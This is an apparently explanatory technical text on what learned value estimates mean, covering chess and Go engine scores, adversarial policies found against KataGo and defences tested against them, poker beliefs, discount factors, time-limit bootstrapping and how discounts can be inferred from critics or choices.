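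### Before and after the search

The network computes its raw value by evaluating the position once, and a playing engine refines that value with search. In AlphaZero's method, each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the running average of every move on the path.

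In an invented example, the raw value is +0.10. Out of 100 simulations, 70 go through move A and average +0.40, while 30 go through move B and average −0.10. The average over all simulations is 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.10 = +0.25, and the average for the better move is +0.40. To compare two engines' scores, a reader has to know which of these three numbers each engine displays.

The raw value already reflects play with search, because it was fitted to games with 800 simulations per move. Searching this particular position can still find a tactic that the network missed. As the search continues, more simulations go through A, and the overall average moves towards +0.40.

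The chess engine Stockfish takes the maximum over its own moves and the minimum over the opponent's replies, so its score assumes the best reply that the search can find. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations lets a network's errors cancel, whereas this minimax rule carries the largest errors up to the position on the board.

### Wins, draws and losses

AlphaZero counts a draw as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that this makes the output an expected score rather than a probability of winning. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, and since July 2019 its networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The single value is the win probability minus the loss probability, so a position with win/draw/loss chances of 30/60/10 percent and a wild one with chances of 60/0/40 percent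 both have a value of +0.20.

The next table uses invented figures for one engine in one position.

| Opponent | Win | Draw | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equal (a copy of the engine) | 30% | 60% | 10% | +0.20 |
| A weaker player | 70% | 25% | 5% | +0.65 |
| A specialist trained to exploit this engine | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.85 |

All three rows can be correct at once because they share the same engine, rules and reward and differ only in $\mu$. A critic trained by self-play learns the first row.

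With three probabilities, a reader can also apply a different scoring rule. In an Armageddon game, a draw counts as a win for Black. If the engine has White in the first row, its value becomes 0.30 − 0.60 − 0.10 = −0.40. This figure is rough, because players will choose different moves when a draw loses for White. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), Leela's developers once trained a network on Armageddon games alone, but its performance suffered because White has so few chances to win from the starting position when strong engines play each other.

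### What a pawn means to Stockfish

Chess engines traditionally give their scores in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth one extra pawn. This reading no longer held for Stockfish as its evaluation moved away from counting material. A November 2022 commit, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), redefined +1.00 to mean that the engine has a 50% chance of winning.

According to Stockfish's FAQ, the developers fitted the curve that relates evaluations to winning chances using games the engine played against itself, with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. At an evaluation of 0.00, the chances of winning and losing are equal and nearly every game is a draw. The FAQ adds that the odds depend on the opponent and the time control, and that a player with a negative score could still win against a weak opponent.

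A logistic curve describes the relationship. If *x* is the score in the new pawns and *s* is the spread, then

$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-x)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+x)/s}}$$

and the rest are draws. A log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives a spread of about 0.20, from a fit to 109 million positions in 2 million games. With that spread, the chance of winning is about 8% at +0.50, 50% at +1.00 and 92% at +1.50.

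The unit also drifts between versions. By the new fit in the same log, an old score of +0.78 should now be displayed as about +1.00. Newer versions may convert smaller advantages into wins, or the scale of the engine's internal score may have changed with its network. Either way, the same displayed number from two versions can stand for different chances of winning.

The chess site Lichess uses a much flatter curve. Its formula, quoted in the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, gives a winning percentage of about 59% at +1.00. The formula gives 50% at 0.00, where Stockfish nearly always draws against itself, so the percentage only makes sense as an expected score with draws counted as half. Stockfish's own curve gives an expected score of about 75% at +1.00. Weaker players would produce a flatter curve because they waste more advantages, though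 part of the gap may come from the change in the unit.

Some scores represent a forced result rather than a forecast of this kind. Since version 16, Stockfish has used scores near 200 to report a forced route into an endgame that its tables list as won. A score of 199.50 means the route takes 25 moves. No opponent can change the result as long as the engine keeps to the route.

### Adjusting Leela's values for the opponent

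Version 0.30 of Leela Chess Zero lets a user enter the players' Elo ratings, whose difference predicts the score of a match. The calibration rating represents how accurately both sides play, and the contempt setting is the rating difference. Less accurate play widens the spread of the win-draw-loss estimate, and a rating advantage shifts it in the stronger player's favour.

In the logistic formula, these changes correspond to a larger *s* and a different *x*. The invented 30/60/10 position has *x* ≈ 0.44 and *s* ≈ 0.66, while 70/25/5 requires *x* ≈ 1.81 and *s* ≈ 0.95. Leela can display its score in the same unit as Stockfish, where +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, so a user would see the score rise from +0.44 to +1.81 for the same position.

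*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a blog post, applies the settings to a single game. Setting both players' ratings to 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw but otherwise left the graph's shape unchanged. Lowering White's rating to 2700 while keeping Black's at 2800 raised Black's winning chances. The adjustment can also change which moves the engine chooses. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Sadler gives the example of asking for opening ideas against an opponent rated 400 points lower, which leads Leela to look for sharper play.

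This method reshapes a self-play forecast without modelling the mistakes a weaker player makes. The developers warn that it leaves the network's move probabilities unchanged, so they recommend searching at least 10,000 positions before trusting the result. The method also doesn't weaken the search, which will still find tactics that players of the stated rating would miss. In the developers' tests, Leela played reasonably even when it started without a rook and a knight, but poorly when it started without a bishop. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) announced a fix for a bug that had reduced the contempt for networks with a high draw rate.

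The method also treats playing strength as a single number. The specialist in the third row of the invented table violates this assumption, because it can beat the engine and still lose to players the engine would easily beat.

### Networks trained on human games

The Maia networks predict the moves human chess players make. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes the original Maia as a network derived from AlphaZero's design that was trained on human games from Lichess and picks its moves without tree search.

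*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks for different ratings with a single network. It takes as input the position and the ratings of the player to move and the opponent. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes these ratings as eleven categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The network's value output was trained on the results of human games. In the notation above, $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the policies of human players with the stated ratings, and a user can change either one without changing the position.

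For a position that wins only by a long and exact sequence of moves, a self-play engine could give +0.90 while a human-trained network gives about 0 for beginners. Both numbers could be right. The human-trained value is an average over the results of people who reached such positions, presumably including games they lost on time. *Maia-2* compares its predicted chances with actual outcomes in 100 bins, a calibration check of the kind a later section describes.

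Maia's values are more direct than Leela's adjusted ones because they come from games that players with the input ratings played. They are also less general, because Maia-2 can't estimate values for a specific opponent, or for play at the level of the best engines, since its top rating category starts at 2000.

### KataGo against an opponent trained to beat it

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and its value output predicts whether it will win the self-play game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built a specialist against KataGo, like the one in the invented table. They froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second network, the adversary, on games against it. They could query the victim's network but had no access to its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it took KataGo's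 replies from KataGo's own network, so its value estimates assumed the opponent it actually faced.

The first adversary steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from such passes and repeated the training. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

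This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

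For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error as the negative logarithm of the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. A forecast of 99% scores 0.01 if it comes true and 4.6 if it doesn't. In the games KataGo lost, the average error stayed well above its self-play level until 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

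The 99% may be an accurate self-play forecast, because a second copy of KataGo with the same blind spot might never attack the ring. Or the network may misjudge the position so badly that its estimate would be wrong even for self-play. One could test this by letting KataGo play both sides from these positions and counting the wins. Wang and colleagues report that deeper search made the victim's judgement of decisive positions more accurate, which suggests that at least some of the error comes from the network itself.

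Search can't fully correct this, because KataGo models the opponent's replies with its own network and so spends little of its search on moves it wouldn't play itself.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

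Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program trained from scratch with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, to see whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

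| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones that it can't win back | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
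| Defender after nine rounds | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The new adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits almost always lost at 4,096, so the nine rounds did make the defender harder to beat. They also taught it to beat all the earlier adversaries. But each defence protected mainly against the attacks it had trained on, even though human players find the variants of the ring much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

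With the convolutional design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays against an equal with the same habits may settle on a way of judging a group's safety that works in its own games but fails on rings. More self-play of the same kind would then make the value estimate more precise for $V^{\pi,\pi}$ but no better for $V^{\pi,\mu}$, where $\mu$ is an exploiter's policy.

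### The same pieces under different rules

The rules of a game are also part of its dynamics. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess. Eight of the variants change which moves are legal but still give +1 for checkmate and 0 for a draw. The ninth counts a forced stalemate as a win instead of a draw, so it changes the reward.

To estimate what the pieces are worth, they took positions from 10,000 self-play games per variant, at one second per move. For each position they listed the differences $d$ between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, along with a constant, and predicted the result with

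$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^\top d)$$

They chose the weights $w$ to minimise the squared difference from the final result, then divided them by the pawn's weight.

| Value in pawns | Ordinary chess | No castling | Stalemate wins | Torpedo: pawns may always advance two squares | Pawns may also step sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.05 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
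| Rook | 5.63 | 5.02 | 4.76 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 9.49 | 8.96 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

The figures for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, which suggests that the method works. When pawns may step sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and Tomašev and colleagues often saw AlphaZero trade a knight for two pawns. All the pieces have lower values in the last two columns because values are measured in pawns and the new rules make pawns stronger. AlphaZero never received a reward for taking a queen, so the 9.5 is a summary of how much a queen helps to win under one set of rules.

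The table's weights were fitted to game results, so they don't show what the value network computes internally. Tomašev and colleagues also retrained the program for every variant, so each column combines the effect of the new rules with the effect of a new policy for both sides. A network trained under the old rules would give its old estimates in the new game, and they would be wrong.

The value of a single position can change just as much. The Chigorin Defence is a somewhat inferior but playable opening for Black in ordinary chess. If pawns may also move sideways, White appears to gain a decisive advantage from it. In a small sample of games at one minute per move, AlphaZero won every game as White from this opening.

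### Poker and the players' beliefs

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so its value depends only on the rules and how both sides will play from then on. In poker, the value also depends on how the players acted earlier.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent makes a last bet of 100. Your hand beats a bluff and loses to anything else. Calling wins 200 chips if the opponent is bluffing and loses 100 otherwise, so if the probability of a bluff is *p*, calling is worth 300*p* − 100. Folding is worth 0. Suppose also that the opponent holds strong and weak hands equally often and always bets the strong ones. If the opponent also bets every weak hand, *p* is 1/2 and the situation is worth 50 chips. If the opponent bets only one weak hand in nine, *p* is 1/10 and calling would lose 70 chips on average, so folding is better and the situation is worth 0.

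Your cards, the bets and the chips on the table are the same in both cases. Only the probabilities of the opponent's hidden cards differ, because they depend on the opponent's policy earlier in the hand. The opponent's best betting policy also depends on what your earlier actions reveal about your cards. ReBeL, a poker program that also learns by self-play, therefore assigns values to the public situation combined with the probabilities of each player's possible hands.

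## The discount factor and the way episodes end

Even when every player's policy is fixed, a value estimate depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and on the rule for ending episodes. Lowering the discount factor can have the same effect on a value as raising the chance that an episode ends early.

### Why agents discount

One reason to discount is a preference for early reward, which makes the discount part of the task. For example, a company that can earn interest prefers to be paid now, and a designer may want a robot to finish its job sooner.

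The discount factor $\gamma$ can also be read as the chance of surviving each step. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that, for any policy, the discounted values in a safe environment equal the undiscounted values in one where the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. The proof multiplies every transition probability by $\gamma$, so the chance of being alive to collect a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, the same factor that discounting would apply to the reward.

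In the short corridor, where $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reward comes on the third step, the agent would have to survive two transitions to reach it, which it would do 81% of the time. A critic trained with discounting in the safe corridor and one trained without discounting in the deadly corridor would both learn a value of 0.81.

Often $\gamma$ is a training aid rather than part of the real goal. A setting of 0.99 is standard for simulated walking robots, though nobody values a metre walked 1% less for each simulation step that passes first. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the real goal is an undiscounted total, a discount below 1 trades one kind of error for another. With bootstrapping, a smaller $\gamma$ passes on less of the noise and error in the critic's estimates, but it also gives less weight to late rewards.

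A similar trade-off arises when researchers infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) proves a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the expert's. A lower discount factor shrinks the part of the bound that comes from scarce data, because fewer policies can then be optimal and there is less room for overfitting. It also enlarges the part that comes from planning over the wrong horizon. With few demonstrations, a horizon shorter than the expert's can therefore give a better policy than the expert's own horizon.

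A constant $\gamma$ also corresponds to a known, constant risk. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Sozou for cases where the risk differs between episodes and the agent doesn't know it. Surviving for a while is then evidence that the risk is low, so the weight on future rewards falls more slowly at long delays. If the risk rate follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, a reward *t* steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$. This is called hyperbolic discounting.

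People don't seem to discount future rewards at a constant rate. Many would take $1 million from a stranger today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. No single $\gamma$ can produce both choices, because it shrinks the later sum relative to the earlier one by the same factor in both cases.

### How far ahead a critic looks

The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. This is the value of receiving a reward of 1 on every step forever. Under the survival reading, where $\gamma$ is the probability of continuing after each step, it is also the average number of rewards the agent collects. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon is 100 steps, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. The half-life, $\ln 0.5/\ln\gamma$, is the delay at which a reward's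 weight falls to one half.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight at a delay of 100 steps | Value of 2 on the 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.00003 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 13.5 steps | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.90 | 1.98 |

The last column matters when an agent must choose between a reward of 1 on the next step and a reward of 2 on the 11th. The early reward is worth 1 at any discount. The late one is worth $2\gamma^{10}$, so an accurate critic rates it below the early one at $\gamma = 0.9$ and above it at $\gamma = 0.99$, even though the rewards and dynamics are the same. The order flips where $\gamma^{10} = 1/2$, at about $\gamma = 0.933$.

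Raising $\gamma$ can also change the preferred action twice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which the left branch of a fork pays 10 at once, while the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10, and above it, the −50 cancels too much of the 50.

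A short effective horizon does not always explain why an agent neglects the future. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, simulated six machine bearings that wear out after 515 to 2,803 steps. A service costs 25, a running bearing costs 1 per step, and a failure costs between 100 and 10,000, depending on the experiment. A failed bearing stays failed and has no running cost. A DQN agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ let all six bearings fail in every run when the failure penalty was 5,000 or less, and an average of 5.7 when it was 10,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that the failures lie so far beyond the 100-step horizon that the penalty hardly counts. They call this a plausible heuristic rather than a proof, and raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 changed little.

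The cost figures give a reason to doubt this explanation. The agent sees each bearing's remaining life, so it can wait until a failure is a few steps away, when the penalty is almost undiscounted. A service at that point costs 25, and running the renewed bearing adds at most 100 after discounting. With accurate Q-values, the agent would therefore service bearings once the penalty was well above 125. It didn't at penalties of 500, 1,000 or 5,000, so the learning process is a more likely cause than the discount.

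At a penalty of 5,000, letting every bearing fail cost 37,534 per episode without discounting, and using a planner that allowed no failures cost 49,176. The agent's neglect was cheaper by this undiscounted total, though not by the discounted one it trained on.

### True endings and time limits

When a robot falls over or a player wins the game, the episode ends and no more reward can follow, so the value after that ending is zero. Many other episodes end because engineers reset the environment after a fixed number of steps so that the agent sees more varied situations. A robot that was still walking at the reset would have gone on earning reward.

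Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the one-step target for a task that has no time limit of its own:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment itself ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "partial-episode bootstrapping" for adding the discounted value estimate of the next state to the reward when an episode stops at a time limit. A common mistake is to use the reward alone as the target both at time limits and at true terminal states.

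Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and could continue forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The true value of every state is 100. If the code treats the time limit as a true ending, the target at the last step is 1, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. A critic that takes the time step as input would learn $100(1 - 0.99^k)$ for a state *k* steps before the limit, which is 9.6 at 10 steps, 50 at 69 steps and 99.3 at 500 steps. In general, the estimate is too low by $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state where the episode stopped.

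A critic that can't see the clock gets a different error. The same state appears sometimes early in an episode and sometimes just before the limit, so the limit looks like a small chance of sudden death. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that chance is about 1 in 1,000 per step, and the one-step estimate settles at

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.999} \approx 91$$

in every state. With episodes of 200 steps it settles at about 67. The mistake works like a lower discount, as the survival reading would predict.

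Pardo and colleagues saw this pattern on a task where a cart balances a pole, with a limit of 1,000 steps. They trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input. The version with this input learned estimates of the return that shrink as the limit approaches, while the other learned a constant estimate.

They also worked out the error in a small gridworld where one goal pays 50 and another pays 20, each move costs 1, staying put is free and every episode stops after three steps. With the clock hidden, a cell that isn't next to a goal has the value

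$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

because a third of the moves from it are the last of their episode. The table applies this formula to cells on the way to the 50-point goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and adds the correct values for comparison.

| Moves to the goal | Correct, three steps left | Correct, one step left | Correct, no time limit | Learned with the clock hidden and the limit treated as an ending |
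|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 0 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 | 12.0 |

Except next to the goal, the learned values are wrong for both tasks. They are too low for an agent with unlimited time, and they predict 12 points for an agent that can't reach the goal before the episode stops. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with these values always walks towards the closest goal, even without enough time to get there. When it bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned to head for the more rewarding goal, and when it had the clock as an input, it learned to stay put if it couldn't arrive in time.

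The input should include the time remaining when the time limit is part of the task. In another example from the same paper, a jump gives a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap that gives −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, so the value of jumping depends on the time left. A one-legged simulated robot, trained on 300-step episodes with the time remaining in its input, learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. The same kind of robot, trained on 200-step episodes with partial-episode bootstrapping instead, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

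Bootstrapping at time limits also affects scores on standard benchmarks. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from it, notably for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily. The paper also lists it among the details that engineers often leave undocumented.

When a time limit cuts an episode off, bootstrapping needs the value of the last state that episode reached. The next entry in the stored data comes after the reset and belongs to a new episode, so using its value would make the estimate for one episode depend on the start of another. For this reason, *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, requires a separately supplied continuation value. It also distinguishes the edge of a batch of collected data, where the episode continues in the next batch.

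The opposite error is to bootstrap through a true ending. If a fall ends the episode and the code adds the critic's estimate for the fallen state, falling can look harmless. The critic has never trained on what follows a fall, so nothing corrects that estimate.

You can check a critic for these errors by plotting its estimates against the number of steps left and comparing similar states early and late in the episode. A decline that begins a few half-lives before the limit suggests that the critic can infer the time and that the code treats the limit as an ending. If the critic can't infer the time, this decline doesn't appear, so you also have to compare the estimates with long runs that continue past the limit. The rule for the task's reward doesn't have to apply to exploration bonuses, because some algorithms count future bonuses past the end of an episode.

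### Discounts that change from state to state

A true ending is equivalent to a discount of zero on one transition. More generally, each state can have its own discount $\gamma(s)$. The weight on a later reward is then the product of the discounts along the way, so a single state with a low $\gamma$ reduces the weight on every reward that comes after it.

AdaGamma learns a state-dependent discount $\gamma(s)$ with a small network whose output stays between 0.900 and 0.999, giving effective horizons of 10 to 1,000 steps. Because $\gamma(s)$ multiplies the critic's estimate inside the target, lowering it makes the target depend less on uncertain later values. A network trained to minimise the TD error can therefore reduce the error by lowering the discount. On a robot-navigation task, this training produced almost the same discount in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. A version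 that used held-out data ended at an average discount of 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments tested.

Wang, Pan and colleagues instead train the network to make the one-step estimate $r + \gamma(s)V(s')$ match a multi-step return computed with a separate reference discount. The standard deviation on the navigation task rose to about 0.022. The reward there barely changed, while the average safety cost fell from 52.5 to 29.4, with a wide spread between runs. On a simulated humanoid, SAC's score rose from 5,371 with a fixed discount to 6,908, although a rival adaptive method reached 6,606. They also report gains over SAC in a four-week live test on the platform of the delivery company JD Logistics.

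AdaGamma's learned discounts differ between states largely because of errors in the critic and old or noisy data, so it would be a mistake to read them as facts about the task. If the critic had exact values for the reference discount, the best match in every state would be the reference discount itself. The differences still change what the estimates mean, so nobody can interpret an AdaGamma critic without also loading its discount network.

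### Mixing horizons and cutting them short

Samiei and colleagues tested which fixed discount works best in small grid environments. In a foraging task with 40 rewards in two clusters, the best discount was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when the rewards lay close together and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when they were scattered. The best horizon was also longer when rewards were rarer. In a task with four rooms and a large prize that disappears after a time limit, a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

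They then trained ten critics with discounts from 0.5 to 1 on the same behaviour. A small network weighted the critics according to the state, and the agent acted on the weighted average of their Q-values. The agent moved through three tasks in sequence and earned between 36 and 40 points per episode in all ten runs. It always learned to take the large prize in the four rooms, but it collected the small rewards there less reliably. The weights settled on one of the better discounts for the four-room task in four runs and favoured worse ones in five others. A good score was therefore weak evidence about which horizon the agent used. In such a mixture, the horizon behind a value estimate can change between states and between training runs.

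Many methods that learn from a fixed dataset shorten the horizon more harshly, by training on short segments of each episode. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can make it impossible to tell which policy is better, however much data there is. In one of their examples, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 on each of $H+1$ steps, but taking it even once leads to a penalty of *M* at the end of the episode, after the segment stops. With *H* = 10 and *M* = 100, the greedy policy's return is 11 within the segment but −89 over the whole episode, while a patient policy's return is 0.

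In another example, the first action decides whether the reward at the end of the episode is 1 or 0. Every training segment starts after that action and stops before the reward, so the segments for both actions look identical.

These proofs apply to learners that see nothing outside the segment. Bootstrapping can get around the limit if the dataset contains every transition and the states record the earlier choice. For example, one-step Q-learning uses segments of length one but still carries the reward back through the long corridor, one state at a time. A critic trained on cropped data lacks this chain of transitions, so its estimates don't account for rewards outside every segment.

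### Reading the discount off the critic

An engineer can usually look up $\gamma$ in the training configuration. If that file is missing, or it is unclear how the code handled episode endings, the engineer can use the Bellman equation as a check. For an on-policy critic with a known training reward, the average of $V(s) - r$ over many transitions should equal $\gamma$ times the average of $V(s')$, so dividing the first average by the second gives $\gamma$.

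In a task that continues indefinitely, with states sampled from the policy's long-run behaviour, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ have the same average. The equation then simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\text{average value}}{\text{average reward per step}}$$

The robot that earns 1 per step should have an average estimate of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the average is 91, the critic may underestimate by 9%, or the code may have treated a 1,000-step limit as an ending. The ratio of 91 to 100 doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it combines the effects of the discount, the endings and the error.

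If the reward is unknown, $\gamma$ can't be determined even from a perfect critic. For any $\gamma$ you choose, setting each state's reward to $V(s)$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected next value satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. If you choose the wrong $\gamma$, you therefore infer the wrong reward.

### Reading the discount off the choices

Behaviour also mixes reward and discount. An agent that chooses a reward of 2 on the 11th step over a reward of 1 on the next step must have a discount above 0.933, provided it values the rewards at 2 and 1. If an observer knows only that the agent is indifferent between the early and late rewards, and sets the early reward to 1, a late reward of 2.87 with $\gamma = 0.9$ explains the indifference as well as a late reward of 1.11 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

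Economists have studied this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options and care about the future. Each option *k* gives an immediate utility $u_k(x)$ in state *x*, plus a random taste shock that the researcher can't see. If the shocks follow a certain standard distribution, the log of the ratio of two options' choice probabilities equals the difference between their values.

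Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start from this relation. Let $p_k$ be the vector of probabilities of choosing *k* in each state, $P_k$ the matrix of transition probabilities after that choice, and $m = -\ln p_K$. The vector *m* measures how much a person gains on average by choosing freely instead of taking a reference option *K*. With the utility of *K* set to zero,

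$$\ln p_k - \ln p_K = u_k + \gamma\,(P_k - P_K)(I - \gamma P_K)^{-1} m$$

The data contain everything in this equation except $u_k$ and $\gamma$. For any discount from 0 up to but not including 1, subtracting the last term from the left side gives utilities that reproduce the observed choices perfectly. This is the non-identification result of Rust (1994) and of Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Abbring and Daljord note that many researchers therefore assume a discount, such as 0.95.

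Xu and colleagues derive a counterpart for inverse reinforcement learning. For any discount strictly between 0 and 1, they write out the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal.

To recover the discount factor, researchers need something that changes a person's future without changing the immediate payoff. In one study that Abbring and Daljord cite, the expected quality of future game releases affects the decision to buy a console today but not how much the buyer enjoys it today. Formally, option *k* has the same utility in two states $x_1$ and $x_2$ that lead to different futures. Subtracting the equation for one state from the equation for the other cancels the utility and leaves an equation with $\gamma$ as its only unknown.

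Abbring and Daljord prove that this equation narrows the possible discounts to a finite set, once values near 1 are excluded, but the set may contain more than one. For example, the right branch of the earlier fork is worth 8 at both $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, so an observer who knew all the rewards and measured that value exactly would still have two candidates. In some cases, including problems about when to stop or when to replace something, only one discount is possible. With several such pairs of states, the true discount must satisfy all the equations, which can rule out the other candidates.

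Magnac and Thesmar's earlier condition always gives a single value for the discount factor. It requires two states to have the same "current value", which is the difference in value between two particular sequences of choices. Abbring and Daljord argue that this requirement is hard to justify in practice. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the approach to people who give extra weight to the present. Their discounting has two parameters, so the method needs at least two restrictions.

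These results also rely on knowing the distribution of the taste shocks. Norets and Tang, cited by Abbring and Daljord, found that without such an assumption, every discount between 0 and 1 can fit the choices. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applied studies usually also make assumptions about the form of the payoffs. With an artificial agent, an experimenter can do better by setting the rewards and delays directly and finding the point at which the choice flips.

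### Values at many discounts

A critic with several outputs, each trained with a different discount on the same policy, contains more information than a single estimate. Let $\rho_t$ be the expected reward at a delay of *t* steps. Then

$$V_\gamma(s) = \rho_0 + \gamma\rho_1 + \gamma^2\rho_2 + \gamma^3\rho_3 + \dots$$

This is a power series in $\gamma$ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each delay. Exact values over a whole range of discounts would determine every coefficient. Of the five worlds in the first section, the short corridor has the series $\gamma^2$ and the long one has $\gamma^{21}$. The other three have the constant series 0.81, so their values are equal at every discount and can't be used to distinguish them.

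In practice there are only a few discounts, and the estimates are noisy. Take the short corridor and suppose we know that all the reward arrives within three steps. Three discounts are then enough in principle. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the exact values are 0.81, 0.9025 and 0.9801, and the reward on the third step is

$$\rho_2 = 222.2\,V_{0.9} - 500\,V_{0.95} + 277.8\,V_{0.99} = 1$$

Because the coefficients are large and have opposite signs, a small error in a value can produce a large error in the recovered rewards. If the critic overestimates the middle value by just 0.01, the recovered rewards change from 0, 0, 1 to about −4.5, 9.5, −4.0. These wrong rewards reproduce all three estimates exactly. This happens because the curves $\gamma^t$ are so similar over this range of discounts.

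Spreading the discounts out makes reward estimates at short delays less sensitive to error. With $\gamma$ at 0, 0.5 and 0.99, the same error in the middle value changes $\rho_2$ by only 0.04. But a value learned with a low discount contains almost no information about distant rewards. At 0.5, the long corridor's reward has a weight of about one in two million. A reader can make the problem more stable by assuming that rewards are never negative or by recovering totals over wide blocks of time, with a loss of detail.

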